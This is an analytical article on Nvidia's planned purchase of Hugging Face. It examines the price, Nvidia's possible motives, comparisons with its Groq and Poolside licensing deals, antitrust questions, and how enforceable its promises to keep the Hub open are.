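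Microsoft's 2018 purchase of GitHub, the site to which people most often compare Hugging Face, gives some support to the price. Microsoft paid $7.5 billion when GitHub had about 28 million users and reportedly took in $200 million to $300 million a year, which works out to around $270 per user and 25 to 38 times revenue. Nvidia would pay about $720 per user, and Hugging Face is much more expensive by both measures. But GitHub's revenue passed $1 billion within about four years, which shows that a mostly free site for developers can grow enough to justify a high price.

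A more recent comparison is the payments company Stripe's $7.5 billion purchase of OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many AI models. OpenRouter can charge a fee on every request, whereas most activity on the Hub brings in no revenue. Semafor's *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion* describes a rush by chipmakers and financial companies to buy businesses built around open models. That suggests Nvidia's price is close to the going rate, though the rush may have pushed that rate too high.

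The better argument for the price is that Hugging Face is worth more to Nvidia than to a buyer who would depend on its revenue. A commenter on the forum Hacker News pointed out that AI programs fetch their models from the Hub by default, and that for a company selling the machines they run on, "owning that default is worth more than any subscription line".

If extra chip sales from owning Hugging Face raised Nvidia's revenue by 1%, the added profit would cover the $12.9 billion price in about five years, leaving aside interest. At the pace of its latest quarter, Nvidia sells about $463 billion worth of products a year and keeps 56% of that revenue as net profit, so a 1% increase would add about $2.6 billion in profit a year.

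The one percent would have to be business that Nvidia would not have won anyway. Most people who train or run large open-weight models already use Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia had a partnership with Hugging Face before it agreed to buy the company. Open-weight models may also need less hardware than the optimists hope. In the same Hacker News thread, one commenter doubted that models running on people's own machines would need anything like the equipment that data centres are installing for OpenAI and Anthropic.

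Nvidia also can't promote its own chips too heavily without damaging what it bought. It has promised to keep the Hub open to other chipmakers' products. In Axios's *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026), Michael Monaghan, a partner at the investment firm Founder ETFs, says neutrality is what "retains the developers". If Nvidia keeps its promise, most of its gain must come from growth in open-weight AI as a whole, and rival chipmakers would share that growth without paying for it.

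Nvidia's revenue has doubled in a year, so a 1% gain would be nearly impossible to detect. Even five years from now, its accounts may not show whether the purchase paid for itself.

### How investors and analysts saw it

The price is small for Nvidia's shareholders. At $224 a share, the company was worth about $5.4 trillion on the day of the signing, so Hugging Face would cost them 0.24% of that, or 54 cents a share. In September, Nvidia's board approved another $150 billion of share repurchases, more than eleven times the price of the deal.

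This makes the share price a poor guide to what the market thought of the purchase. Even if investors believed the entire price was wasted, they should have marked Nvidia's shares down by only about 54 cents, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary daily movement. The movement on September 3 is even less informative because The Information had reported the buyer and the price after the market closed on August 26, so traders had already had several days to react.

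They also had much bigger news to consider, Nvidia's new forecast that its revenue would grow by about 70% in its 2028 fiscal year, when analysts had expected 44%. In *Nvidia postQ*, a research note from S&P Global, Kyal (2026) treats that forecast as the main story and the acquisition as an addition to it. Kyal thinks the purchase will probably help to diversify Nvidia's business model. It can do little to diversify Nvidia's income, though, because Nvidia takes in as much in three hours as Hugging Face does in a year.

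Morningstar's *Nvidia* is more accurate in calling the deal immaterial to Nvidia's future results. The investment research firm still approves of the deal as "both a wise offensive and defensive move", and it values Nvidia's shares at $310, far above the $224 at which they were trading. Nvidia is worth trillions of dollars, so its shareholders would hardly notice if it overpaid by several billion, and their calm is weak evidence that the price was right.

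## Why Nvidia wants Hugging Face

Hugging Face's revenue can't justify the price, so the case for the deal depends on how the Hub could help Nvidia's other businesses. In his announcement, Huang gave fairly lofty reasons, such as broadening access to AI. Analysts and journalists have proposed more commercial reasons, most of which involve helping Nvidia sell chips.

### Free models and the demand for chips

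Two products are complements when people use them together, so that a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other. Cheaper flights, for example, raise demand for hotels. AI models and accelerators are complements because a model needs hardware to run on. Nolan applies this to the deal, arguing that people who download open-weight models from the Hub have to run them somewhere, usually on Nvidia's GPUs.

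Suppose an insurer uses a closed model to summarise claims. Each month it processes 40 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. At an average of $3 per million tokens, it pays the model's maker $120,000. It then switches to an open-weight model and rents a cluster of eight Nvidia H100 GPUs for $80 an hour, Hugging Face's list price. Over a month of 730 hours the cluster costs $58,400, about half the old bill. (The volume and the $3 price are only illustrative, and the example assumes that one cluster can handle the work.)

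Whether Nvidia gains depends on what the model's maker was doing with the $120,000. Suppose it spent half of the money on computing:

| Monthly spending | Closed model, half of computing on Nvidia chips | Closed model, all computing on Nvidia chips | Open-weight model on rented GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer's bill | $120,000 | $120,000 | $58,400 |
| Computing | $60,000 | $60,000 | $58,400 |
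| Computing on Nvidia chips | $30,000 | $60,000 | $58,400 |

The insurer's switch nearly doubles spending on Nvidia machines if the maker ran half its work on Google's or Amazon's chips, but barely changes it if the maker used only Nvidia's. Closed models need chips too, and their makers are among Nvidia's largest customers, so the complement argument is weaker than it first sounds.

The insurer has $61,600 a month left over, though, and might spend some of it on work it couldn't afford before, such as having a model read every customer email. It may also need more GPUs than a large AI company would for the same work, because its cluster probably sits idle at night, while the AI company keeps its machines busy by combining requests from many customers.

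Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager at Argent Capital Management, told Axios that Nvidia wants to "commoditize other layers of the AI technology stack". More competition among models and cloud companies would lower prices in those layers, and Nvidia would receive a larger share of what customers spend on AI.

However, Nvidia also owns stakes in those other layers. *Nvidia's $13 billion Hugging Face bet reveals Jensen Huang's vision* (Estrada, 2026) reports that Kress told analysts in August 2026 that the company had invested nearly $50 billion in AI labs developing advanced models, almost four times the price of Hugging Face. If free models forced those labs to cut their prices, Nvidia's stakes would lose value and the labs would have less money for chips. Morningstar instead expects companies to use open models for heavy, monotonous work and keep paying for closed ones where mistakes are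 expensive. Nvidia could then sell chips for both kinds of model.

The Hub doesn't make many models itself, so Nvidia would have to increase demand mainly by making other people's models easier to use. *Nvidia's Hugging Face deal is a bet on open models* (Kerravala, 2026) argues that companies struggle to choose a model, prove that it is safe, test it on their own data, run it cheaply and defend the choice to a risk committee, and that model quality no longer holds them back. In his announcement, Huang lists nearly the same problems as areas where Nvidia could help: reliability, safety, model evaluation, inference and deployment.

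Nvidia's spending could plausibly lead to chip sales this way. Companies already have a reason to try open models because, as DW notes, they tend to be cheaper than closed ones. But it is hard to know how many companies are held back by problems that a better Hub would solve. Kerravala's evidence that businesses have embraced open models comes from two industry events held that week.

### Customers that design their own chips

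Nvidia depends heavily on a few buyers. Ellerbroek estimates that about 70% of Nvidia's revenue comes from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI. Some of these companies are trying to rely less on Nvidia. TechRepublic's *Nvidia’s $12.9B Hugging Face Bet* reports that OpenAI is developing its own processors, Google and Amazon are expanding their ranges of AI chips, and Anthropic is making more use of Amazon's Trainium.

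Morningstar calls the purchase partly defensive, in case OpenAI and Anthropic both shift towards chips of their own. A bank or hospital that runs an open-weight model is a safer customer because it won't design its own chips. Forlini writes that Nvidia therefore sees open-weight models as a core source of future revenue.

Nvidia was already widening its customer base before it agreed to buy Hugging Face. Nvidia's *Revenue by Market Platform* separates data centre sales to hyperscalers from sales to all other customers, such as smaller cloud companies and manufacturers. The other customers' share of data centre sales fell from 52% in the quarter to April 2024 to 31% in the quarter to October 2025, then rose to 45% in the quarter to July 2026. According to Fortune (2026), Kress said in August that these customers would come to make up roughly half of the data centre business, about the same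 share as in early 2024.

In the most recent quarter, however, the share of sales going to customers other than hyperscalers slipped slightly, to 44%. Sales to those customers nearly tripled from a year earlier, to $47.5 billion, but hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion, according to secwatch.observer.

These figures probably also make the business look more diverse than it is. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q1 FY2027* reports that Anthropic gets Nvidia computing capacity through Amazon, Microsoft and the smaller cloud company CoreWeave, among others. When CoreWeave buys GPUs and rents them to a large AI lab, Nvidia gains a customer but still depends on the lab's spending. This helps explain why Ellerbroek's figure is 70% even though hyperscalers directly account for only about half of Nvidia's revenue.

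A hospital that runs an open model on Nvidia GPUs rented from Amazon adds to Amazon's purchases from Nvidia. Amazon would be glad to rent the hospital its own Trainium chips instead, but it has to stock what its customers ask for. Thousands of businesses have programs that already run on CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, so they have a good reason to ask for Nvidia GPUs. That gives Nvidia some protection even when customers rent from a hyperscaler.

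### Nemotron and Nvidia's other models

Nvidia also publishes its own models. In his announcement, Huang says Nvidia has more than 500 models and more than 250 datasets on the Hub, and calls the company the Hub's "largest contributor" of open models and data. He doesn't explain how he measured this, but he can hardly mean Nvidia's share of all models on the Hub, since 500 is only about one in 6,000 of them.

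The best-known family is Nemotron, language models for businesses that want to build AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps. *Nvidia Commits $26 Billion in Cloud Compute to Build Open-Weight AI Models* lists three sizes of Nemotron 3: Nano with 30 billion parameters, Super with roughly 100 billion, and Ultra with around 500 billion. Nvidia also makes Cosmos, for simulating the physical world, and GR00T, for controlling humanoid robots.

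Nemotron 3 Super, from early 2026, has about 120 billion parameters but uses only about 12 billion of them for each token, which makes it fast for its size. *Open-Source Speed Demon* compares it with leading Chinese models of the time. On PinchBench, a test of how well models control an agent, Super scored 85.6%, against 84.8% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, and 84.5% for Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen3.5. On RULER, Nvidia's own test of how well models handle very long texts, Super beat the same Qwen model by less than half a point. Super was competitive on these tests but not clearly ahead, and Chinese developers have released stronger models since.

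Nvidia plans to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models, according to a regulatory filing cited in The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap*. The article also reports that executives confirmed the plan to WIRED. The spending would average $5.2 billion a year, or about 1% of Nvidia's current sales. Nolan says Nvidia has "already invested tens of billions" in its models, probably mistaking this plan for money spent.

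Even the $26 billion may overstate how much Nvidia is spending on models. *Nvidia Commits $26 Billion* describes it as cloud computing. Jon Peddie Research quotes Kress as saying that Nvidia's cloud agreements and data centre leases support the design and testing of chips, networking products and self-driving software as well as the open models. GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings* puts the cloud agreements at $29 billion in mid-2026. That is close to $26 billion, which suggests that the earlier figure may have covered all of this research.

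According to The Decoder, Nvidia gives its models away to compete with the Chinese labs that dominate open-weight AI and to keep developers on its hardware. Nvidia can design a model to run especially well on its own chips, so a business that adopts Nemotron has another reason to buy those chips. The models also give Nvidia some protection if other companies stop releasing their weights or the US government restricts Chinese models, because people with GPUs would still have something free to run.

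Nvidia can already distribute Nemotron on the Hub without owning it, because anyone can upload a model for free. It has more trouble getting people to build on its models, and it isn't among the three largest sources of adapted models there. Forlini suggests that Nvidia could win more users by advertising its models on the Hub if it owned the site, although heavy promotion would be hard to reconcile with its promises of neutrality.

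### Selling computing time

Nvidia and Hugging Face have sold computing time together before. Fox Business' *Nvidia to buy AI platform Hugging Face for nearly $13B* dates their collaboration to 2023. In August of that year, they announced that developers would be able to train models through Hugging Face on DGX Cloud, Nvidia's GPU rental service. A developer could pick a model on the Hub and train it without buying hardware. Nvidia leased many of the machines from cloud companies and rented them out again with its own software.

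This arrangement made Nvidia a competitor of the cloud companies that buy most of its chips. Nvidia reportedly scaled the business back about a year before the Hugging Face deal. Nolan argues that the purchase would bring the company back into that business through Hugging Face's paid services.

She also suggests that Hugging Face's customers could use some of the computing capacity that Nvidia might otherwise pay for and leave idle. Nvidia has guaranteed some computing deals for its customers, which can leave it paying for machines that nobody else wants. When a developer asked for a GPU to run a model, Hugging Face could send the job to one of those machines, and almost any price above the cost of electricity would reduce Nvidia's loss.

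Hugging Face could plausibly help Nvidia find users for its idle cloud capacity, but it is far too small to make much difference. At $150 million a year, it would need nearly two centuries to bring in the $29 billion that Nvidia has committed to cloud agreements. Nvidia would only need to find users for the idle part, but it hasn't published how large that is. Kress says Nvidia's own researchers use the cloud agreements heavily.

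Nvidia has also promised other kinds of support whose risks Hugging Face could do little to reduce. GfxSpeak reports credit support of up to $105 billion tied to a single OpenAI campus in Ohio. If a project of that size failed, hobbyists and small companies renting a few GPUs at a time would not fill it. Nvidia already has another way to limit such risks. According to The Information, it lined up Blackstone, Apollo, Goldman Sachs and other firms in August to finance $500 billion of AI infrastructure purchases, so that it would no longer be the lender of last resort for AI companies.

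An outlet for spare capacity would be most valuable in a slump, when there are few renters. But Hugging Face's customers would probably be cutting back then too.

### Early knowledge of what developers build

Naveen Chhabra, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, thinks the purchase would give Nvidia valuable intelligence. He told Axios that Nvidia would see which models are trending, which datasets customers download and which designs are gaining popularity "weeks before they hit mainstream tech news".

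The Hub's public download counts and likes already show which models are popular. An owner could see more, including which companies download a model, what they search for, how much hardware they rent, and which models they try briefly and abandon. This data would help Nvidia's salespeople find businesses that have just started testing large models.

A few weeks' notice would help less with chip design, which takes years. According to a summary in *Open-Source AI*, a set of online notes on myknowledgebase-9d6.pages.dev and not a strong source, Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2026 that building its own models gives Nvidia experience with new designs and informs its hardware two to three years ahead. Nvidia's researchers would learn more from training a model than from tracking its downloads.

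Early knowledge of new model designs would be more useful for software. When a laboratory invents a new kind of model, someone has to write code that runs it efficiently on each type of chip, and the first chipmaker to have that code gets the early users. The Hugging Face staff who maintain the transformers library often have to add support for a model before its release, so they may learn of a new design before the public does. But Nvidia probably hears about many important models early already, because their makers want them to run well on the most common chips at release.

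### The open-weights letter

Huang also connects the purchase with politics in his announcement. He says he "coauthored an open letter" on the importance of open weights and repeats several of its arguments.

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is the original version of that letter, dated July 24 and signed by 25 companies and organisations. The signatories include Nvidia, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir, Mistral, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Huang shared it in his first post on X. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* notes that the letter came four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, though the text never mentions China.

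The signatories recall that in the 1980s, advocates of open-source software challenged companies that kept their code secret. They argue that open-weight models would let startups, universities and public institutions use advanced AI without training their own models or paying top prices for every task. Customers could also keep control of their data and avoid being locked in to one supplier.

They concede that a developer loses control of weights after releasing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that a ban would be the wrong response because people defending against AI-assisted cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and outside researchers can find flaws in models they can examine. They also argue that relying on a few closed models would leave everyone exposed if one failed.

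The signatories want policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and invest in shared datasets and tools. They defend distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, as a normal technique, but accept targeted measures against unlawful copying. They also want startups and researchers to have wider access to computing, which would presumably increase demand for GPUs.

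Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) interprets the letter as an attempt to discourage the government from limiting open models on safety grounds. He considers worry about such limits reasonable because the government had forced Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, off the market for nearly three weeks that summer. Semafor's *Tech leaders back open-source AI* (2026) also describes the letter as an effort to prevent restrictions.

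It isn't clear how much of the campaign was Huang's work. Willison writes that Microsoft "shepherded" the letter, while Fortune (2026) describes a coalition led by Microsoft and Nvidia. By August 2, according to Willison, 235 companies had signed. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a later version of the letter with more signatories, omits Anthropic but includes Amazon, Google and OpenAI, which sell access to closed models, and Nvidia's rivals AMD and Intel.

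The chipmakers' signatures fit the complement argument, since companies that sell accelerators benefit from free models to run on them. A ban on Chinese models would remove many of the strongest models that businesses can run on their own GPUs, so Nvidia has a commercial interest in preventing one.

Buying Hugging Face would not obviously add to this influence. Both companies already supported open models, and Huang could already get a hearing in Washington. The purchase might even weaken the campaign. Delangue has argued for open models as the head of an independent company, but as an Nvidia employee he would be easier to dismiss as a spokesman for a firm that sells the hardware. Nvidia would also become answerable for the Chinese models on the Hub, which could give officials a new way to pressure it.

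### What ownership would add

Nvidia already gets most of these benefits without owning Hugging Face, so a sceptic can fairly ask why it should pay $12.9 billion.

Kerravala argues that Hugging Face had too little money for a company of its importance. Storage, bandwidth, security checks and testing tools are expensive, and $150 million a year is not much for running the main library of open models. Nvidia could recover those costs through chip sales. But Hugging Face had turned down $500 million from Nvidia less than a year earlier. If Nvidia had only wanted to improve the Hub, it could also have donated computing time or signed a larger commercial contract, although the founders might have worried about depending on Nvidia in that case too.

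Full ownership would also prevent other companies from buying Hugging Face, which no partnership could guarantee. Amazon or Google could have bought it and made their own chips the easiest choice for millions of developers. Nvidia might then have lost sales worth far more than Hugging Face's revenue, even if owning the company would never have brought in many new sales. Dan Ives of the investment firm Yorkville Ives told Estrada that there was "a scarcity in the Hugging Face asset", and there is only one site of its kind and size. Keeping it from rivals seems the most convincing explanation for buying the whole company at such a price, but there is little direct evidence for this motive, and Huang has denied it.

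Huang's resignation in November makes Nvidia's motives harder to judge, because he was the deal's main advocate there. Le Monde Informatique's *Hugging Face défend l’IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang* (2026) describes uncertainty about Nvidia's strategy after the departure of a leader who actively defended open models. Delangue responded by reaffirming his commitment to open-source AI. Wheatley reports that Nvidia's chairman, Harvey Jones, has ruled out bringing Huang back.

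A new chief executive may care less about open models as a cause, but would still have customers who design their own chips. So far, Kress has told analysts that "it's business as usual at Nvidia". On December 4, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that Nvidia was keeping to its original timetable.

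## How the deal compares with Groq and Poolside

Nvidia has to wait until 2027 for Hugging Face because it is buying the whole company and regulators must clear the purchase first. Its two other large deals of the past year, with the chipmaker Groq in December 2025 and the model builder Poolside in August 2026, were quicker. In each, Nvidia licensed the company's technology and hired many of its people but left the company in business. It had already done this on a smaller scale with the chip startup Enfabrica. Shibu (2025), in *This AI Startup Just Received $900 Million From Nvidia*, reports that Nvidia spent more than $900 million to license Enfabrica's technology and hire its chief executive and other staff.

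### Groq

Groq designs chips for inference. A GPU keeps most of a model's weights in separate memory chips and has to fetch them repeatedly as the model generates text. Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Groq deal* (2025) explains that Groq's chip instead holds weights in hundreds of megabytes of very fast memory on the processor, which shortens the delay. Because each chip has so little of this memory, even a small model of 3.5 gigabytes needs several chips, and a large one can need hundreds.

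On December 24, 2025, Groq announced that it had licensed its inference technology to Nvidia on a non-exclusive basis, so it could still license the technology to others. Groq's founder Jonathan Ross, president Sunny Madra and other employees moved to Nvidia. Simon Edwards, the chief financial officer, became chief executive of the remaining business, including GroqCloud, which runs models for customers on Groq's chips.

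CNBC reported that Nvidia was buying Groq for $20 billion, a figure it got from Alex Davis, whose firm Disruptive had invested in Groq. But PYMNTS's *Nvidia Acquires Tech and Talent From Inference Chip Maker Groq* quotes an Nvidia spokesperson as saying, "We haven't acquired Groq."

Nvidia's accounts make that denial look rather technical. According to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026), the company's annual report puts the price at $13.0 billion at closing plus $4.0 billion within a year, or about $17 billion in total. Nvidia recorded $2.5 billion of this as technology and $14.4 billion as goodwill, which is what a buyer pays beyond the value of the assets it can list separately. Goodwill includes the value of an experienced team of engineers. US accounting rules allow goodwill only when a company acquires a business, so for accounting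 purposes Nvidia did acquire one, even though it bought no shares in Groq.

It isn't clear what accounts for the other $3 billion. It could be pay for the engineers who moved, which Nvidia would record as an expense later, or Davis's figure may have been too high.

Nvidia took none of Groq's customer contracts, according to an unsigned longform.social analysis of the annual report. Investors had valued Groq at nearly $7 billion before the deal. TNW's *Nvidia pays Poolside $6bn to license its model factory* reports that investors, including Nvidia, valued the remaining company at $3.5 billion in an August 2026 funding round. So Groq still has a business, but it now has to compete with the people who designed its chips.

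In August 2026, Nvidia announced that Groq 3 LPX, an accelerator for fast inference, was in full production. Eight months is very little time to design and manufacture a new chip, so Groq's engineers had presumably done much of the work before they moved to Nvidia.

### Poolside

Poolside builds open-weight models that write software. Eiso Kant, a software developer, and Jason Warner, a former chief technology officer of GitHub, founded it in 2023 (Kwon, 2026, *엔비디아, 첨단 오픈소스 AI 개발사 우회 인수*). The company attracted attention for its work for governments and the military.

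The founders told investors in a letter that they had run out of computing power. At the end of 2025 they had six weeks to raise $2 billion for a cluster of 40,000 Nvidia chips, but they didn't close the funding in time and lost the cluster. They also expected the leading models of 2027 to need a cluster more than ten times as large.

Nvidia agreed to pay Poolside $6 billion for a non-exclusive licence to Model Factory, the software Poolside used to build its models, and to offer jobs to 109 of its employees. Nvidia is also investing $1 billion in Poolside at a valuation of $12 billion before the new money, which works out to about 7.7% of the company. Forkast counts both payments and calls it a $7 billion deal.

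The founders told investors that this was "not an acquisition and it is not an acquihire" (buying a company to get its staff). Nvidia didn't buy the company, but the claim that this wasn't an acquihire is harder to accept. Kant had said a month earlier that fewer than 115 engineers and researchers worked on Poolside's model, so Nvidia's offers would cover nearly all of them. The licence fee comes to $55 million for each person offered a job. Amir Efrati of The Information found it unclear why Nvidia was paying so much, and Nvidia hasn't explained.

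Poolside also plans to pay its investors much as if they had sold, distributing the whole $6 billion to them by the end of 2027. The founders, unlike Groq's, are staying, but they told investors that they were "not ready to share the updated vision". Poolside Infrastructure Company, which Poolside spun out in January, is building a large data centre in Texas.

Kwon, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the engineers who move will work on Nemotron. According to TNW, Nvidia is working towards a trillion-parameter open model, about twice the size of the largest Nemotron 3. The deal is little more than three months old, so it is too early to judge what the new staff have contributed.

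### Why a buyer may prefer a licence

In the United States, companies must notify the antitrust agencies before one buys shares or assets of another above a certain value, which was about $126 million when Nvidia made the Groq deal. They then have to wait, usually for 30 days, and for much longer if the agencies ask for more documents. An exclusive licence can count as a purchase of assets because the seller gives up the technology. A non-exclusive licence normally doesn't count, and neither does hiring people. (Nvidia's $1 billion investment in Poolside is a purchase of shares and may have needed its own notification.)

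A licensing deal like the one with Groq is much faster than an acquisition. Nvidia and Groq announced their agreement on December 24, and Nvidia had made the $13.0 billion closing payment by the end of its financial year on January 25. Nvidia expects the Hugging Face deal to take four to ten months. A licence also lowers the risk that a regulator will block the deal, which matters to Nvidia because it had to give up a $40 billion bid for the chip designer Arm in 2022. The buyer can also take the people and technology it wants without taking on the company's customers, debts and lawsuits.

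In return, the buyer gets weaker rights. Nvidia can't stop Groq or Poolside from licensing the same technology to AMD. But a competitor would probably pay much less for a chip design or a training system without the people who understand it.

Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, similarly saw antitrust as a risk in the Groq deal and said the non-exclusive licence might preserve a "fiction of competition", according to IEEE ComSoc's *Groq and Nvidia in non-exclusive AI Inference technology licensing agreement* (2025). In a March letter to Huang, the US senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) wrote that the Groq deal "appears to be structured to evade scrutiny by antitrust regulators". The market analyst Peddie, in *Nvidia makes a dramatic, gigantic acquisition-licensing deal with Groq*, also writes that the structure avoids such scrutiny and that it brought investors and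 employees large payouts.

The senators also wrote that Nvidia would get "all of Groq's assets", which is inaccurate because Nvidia did not get GroqCloud. Their main complaint is stronger, since Groq sold an alternative to Nvidia's GPUs and Nvidia now employs the people who led Groq. Kwon expects similar criticism in Congress over Poolside, but the case there is weaker because Poolside was a customer for Nvidia's chips and competed only with Nvidia's free models.

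A company that avoids advance notification can still face an investigation, and US agencies can challenge a deal after it closes. In 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined Microsoft's deal with the AI startup Inflection, in which Microsoft had hired most of the staff and licensed the technology. The authority decided that the deal was a merger it could review, then cleared it. By the time a regulator finishes such a review, the engineers have been in their new jobs for months, and a court can hardly order them to return to their old ones.

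### Why a licence would not suit Hugging Face

News of the Poolside deal broke on August 20, 2026, three days before the first report that Hugging Face was for sale. Nvidia must have been negotiating both deals at about the same time. So it knew how to arrange a licence but chose to buy Hugging Face outright, probably because a licence would have given it very little.

Nvidia, like anyone else, can already use Hugging Face's main libraries and download the Hub's public models, and Hugging Face couldn't sell it broader rights to other people's work. Hiring would have been more useful. Nvidia could have offered jobs to the people who maintain transformers and llama.cpp, much as Hugging Face hired the llama.cpp team in February.

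The Hub is different because its value lies in a running site and the people who use it. It has user accounts, stored files and contracts with paying customers, and programs fetch models from it by default. If Nvidia had hired 300 of Hugging Face's 700 employees and left the rest to run the site, those programs would have kept fetching models from a Hub that Nvidia did not control and had just made less reliable. The remaining shareholders could have sold the Hub to Amazon or Google.

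Nvidia probably could not have acquired the Hub without facing a merger review. Buying the website and the customer contracts instead of the company's shares would have been a purchase of assets, which at this price would also have required notification.

Regulators will therefore have more influence over this deal than over the Groq deal. They can question developers and rival chipmakers and ask for conditions before Nvidia takes control.

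### Largest or second-largest

Semafor calls Hugging Face Nvidia's second-largest deal, after Groq at $20 billion. It would still rank second with Groq counted at the $17 billion in Nvidia's accounts. Hugging Face would be the largest only among purchases of whole companies, where the current record is the roughly $7 billion Nvidia paid for Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking equipment. 3DTested's *Nvidia buys AI chip startup Groq's assets for $20 billion* also uses the Mellanox figure for comparison.

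| Deal | Agreed | Size | What Nvidia pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | 2025 | $17 billion in Nvidia's accounts, $20 billion in the press | Licence and staff |
| Hugging Face | 2026 | $12.9 billion, including up to $1.0 billion for employees | Whole company |
| Mellanox | 2019 | About $7 billion | Whole company |
| Poolside | 2026 | $7 billion, including $1 billion for shares | Licence, staff and a small stake |
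| Enfabrica | 2025 | More than $900 million | Licence and staff |

Both rankings leave out the failed bid for Arm and Nvidia's commitments to its customers, some of which are far larger. TNW reports that in August Nvidia halved a $250 billion commitment to OpenAI to $125 billion, which is still nearly ten times the price of Hugging Face.

### From chips to distribution

The three deals cover different stages between making a chip and getting a model to its users. The Groq deal gave Nvidia a design for chips that run models quickly. The Poolside deal is bringing it people and software for building models, and the Hugging Face deal would add the site where developers find models. Nvidia could then have Poolside's former engineers build a Nemotron model, publish the model on its own Hub, and sell customers the chips to run it.

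In the *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* section of its annual report, Nvidia told investors in February 2026 that open-source AI depends on adoption by developers and warned that "if deployed on our competitors' platforms, it could reduce demand for our products". Each deal reduces that risk a little. Customers who want quicker answers than a GPU gives can buy Groq's technology from Nvidia, and those worried about relying on Chinese models may get a stronger Nemotron. Axios describes Nvidia as using its wealth to tighten its hold on the software and development tools around its chips.

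Poolside's founders predicted in their letter that open-source models would turn human-level AI into a commodity, leaving software and accounting work with low margins. That would suit Nvidia, which earns its money from hardware.

It is less certain that Nvidia planned the three deals together. Groq's chips competed with Nvidia's GPUs, so Nvidia had a reason to want them whatever it thought about open models. Poolside needed a new direction after losing its cluster, and Delangue says he approached Huang about Hugging Face. Nvidia may have had a general aim of supporting open models and enough cash to act when each company became available.

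## What Nvidia has promised about openness

In its Form 8-K and in Huang's announcement, both on September 3, 2026, Nvidia promised to keep Hugging Face open to every model maker and to rival chips after the sale. Almost nobody outside the two companies could enforce these promises unless a regulator turns them into conditions.

Nvidia made three commitments in the 8-K, according to Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a page on a website that tracks promises by public figures. Nvidia said that the platform will stay open, that model makers and users will keep uploading and downloading the models and datasets they choose, and that the platform will keep supporting "other silicon vendors", meaning companies that make competing chips. It did not name any of these vendors.

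Huang writes in his announcement that "NVIDIA compute will not be required" to build on Hugging Face or deploy models through it. He says developers will choose their own clouds, inference providers and frameworks (the software toolkits used to build models). He also says Hugging Face will continue to support open models "from every model builder" and will keep its name and emoji.

Huang made the promise about Nvidia compute on Nvidia's website while he was chief executive, as well as on his personal X account, so it is Nvidia's promise too. Inside the Suits attributes it only to the X account, which makes the promise look weaker now that he has left the company.

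| Promise | Where Nvidia made it | What would clearly break it |
|---|---|---|
| The platform stays open | 8-K and announcement | Closing the Hub to the public |
| People upload and download what they choose | 8-K | Deleting a competitor's lawful models |
| Open models from every builder keep their support | Announcement | Barring a rival laboratory's models from the transformers library |
| Rival chips keep their support | 8-K and announcement | Removing the code that runs models on AMD's chips |
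| Nobody has to use Nvidia hardware | Announcement | Offering paid inference on Nvidia GPUs only |
| Developers choose their cloud and inference provider | Announcement | Cutting off every provider except Nvidia's partners |

Nvidia has little reason to do anything as blunt as the examples in the last column. It could do milder things without clearly breaking its word, mainly because "support" is a vague term. Suppose a laboratory releases a new model, and Hugging Face's engineers get it running well on Nvidia's GPUs the same day but take four months to do the same for AMD's. Nvidia could still say that Hugging Face supports AMD.

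Inside the Suits proposes a stricter test, which is whether people can still upload, download and serve a model built for AMD or Intel chips "on equal footing". The test is sensible, but Nvidia hasn't promised to meet it. Huang promises developers a choice of hardware, but he doesn't promise to treat the choices equally or mention how the Hub will rank search results or route requests to inference providers.

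He also doesn't mention prices, and Nvidia could probably charge heavy users for downloads that are now free and still call the platform open. He doesn't say what Nvidia's staff could learn about competitors that keep unpublished models in private repositories, or whether Hugging Face would have its own board. He gives no end date for any of the promises, so a reader could take them as permanent or as describing Nvidia's current plans.

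Governments could also override the promises. According to secwatch.observer, Nvidia warns investors in the 8-K that government restrictions on open-source models could affect the platform. If the United States banned some Chinese models, for example, Nvidia would have to remove them.

### Who could enforce the promises

Nobody can hold Nvidia to its promises about openness yet, because it won't control the Hub until the sale closes. Inside the Suits marks each promise it tracks as "not yet due" and plans to check them at closing and a year later.

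Even if the merger agreement contains the promises in the 8-K, they would be hard to enforce after closing. Hugging Face could in principle sue Nvidia for breaking them, but Nvidia would own Hugging Face and choose its directors, who would be very unlikely to approve a lawsuit against their parent company. The former stockholders would already have their money and would struggle to show that they had lost anything. Merger agreements also normally state that outsiders can't enforce them, and such a clause would rule out a claim by AMD or by a user with a model on the Hub.

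The two companies haven't announced any plan to give an outside body, such as a foundation, the right to enforce the promises.

Huang's announcement is weaker still as a legal document. A blog post about a company's plans isn't ordinarily a contract with its readers. A developer could argue in an American court that they had reasonably relied on a clear promise and were harmed when Nvidia broke it, but "open platform" is probably too vague for that. The sentence about Nvidia compute is more precise and would make a better case.

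Nvidia's shareholders could sue over a misleading statement in the 8-K. They would have to show that the statement was misleading when Nvidia filed the document, so a sincere change of mind two years later wouldn't be enough. They would also have to show that the statement mattered to investors, which is difficult for a purchase worth 0.24% of the company.

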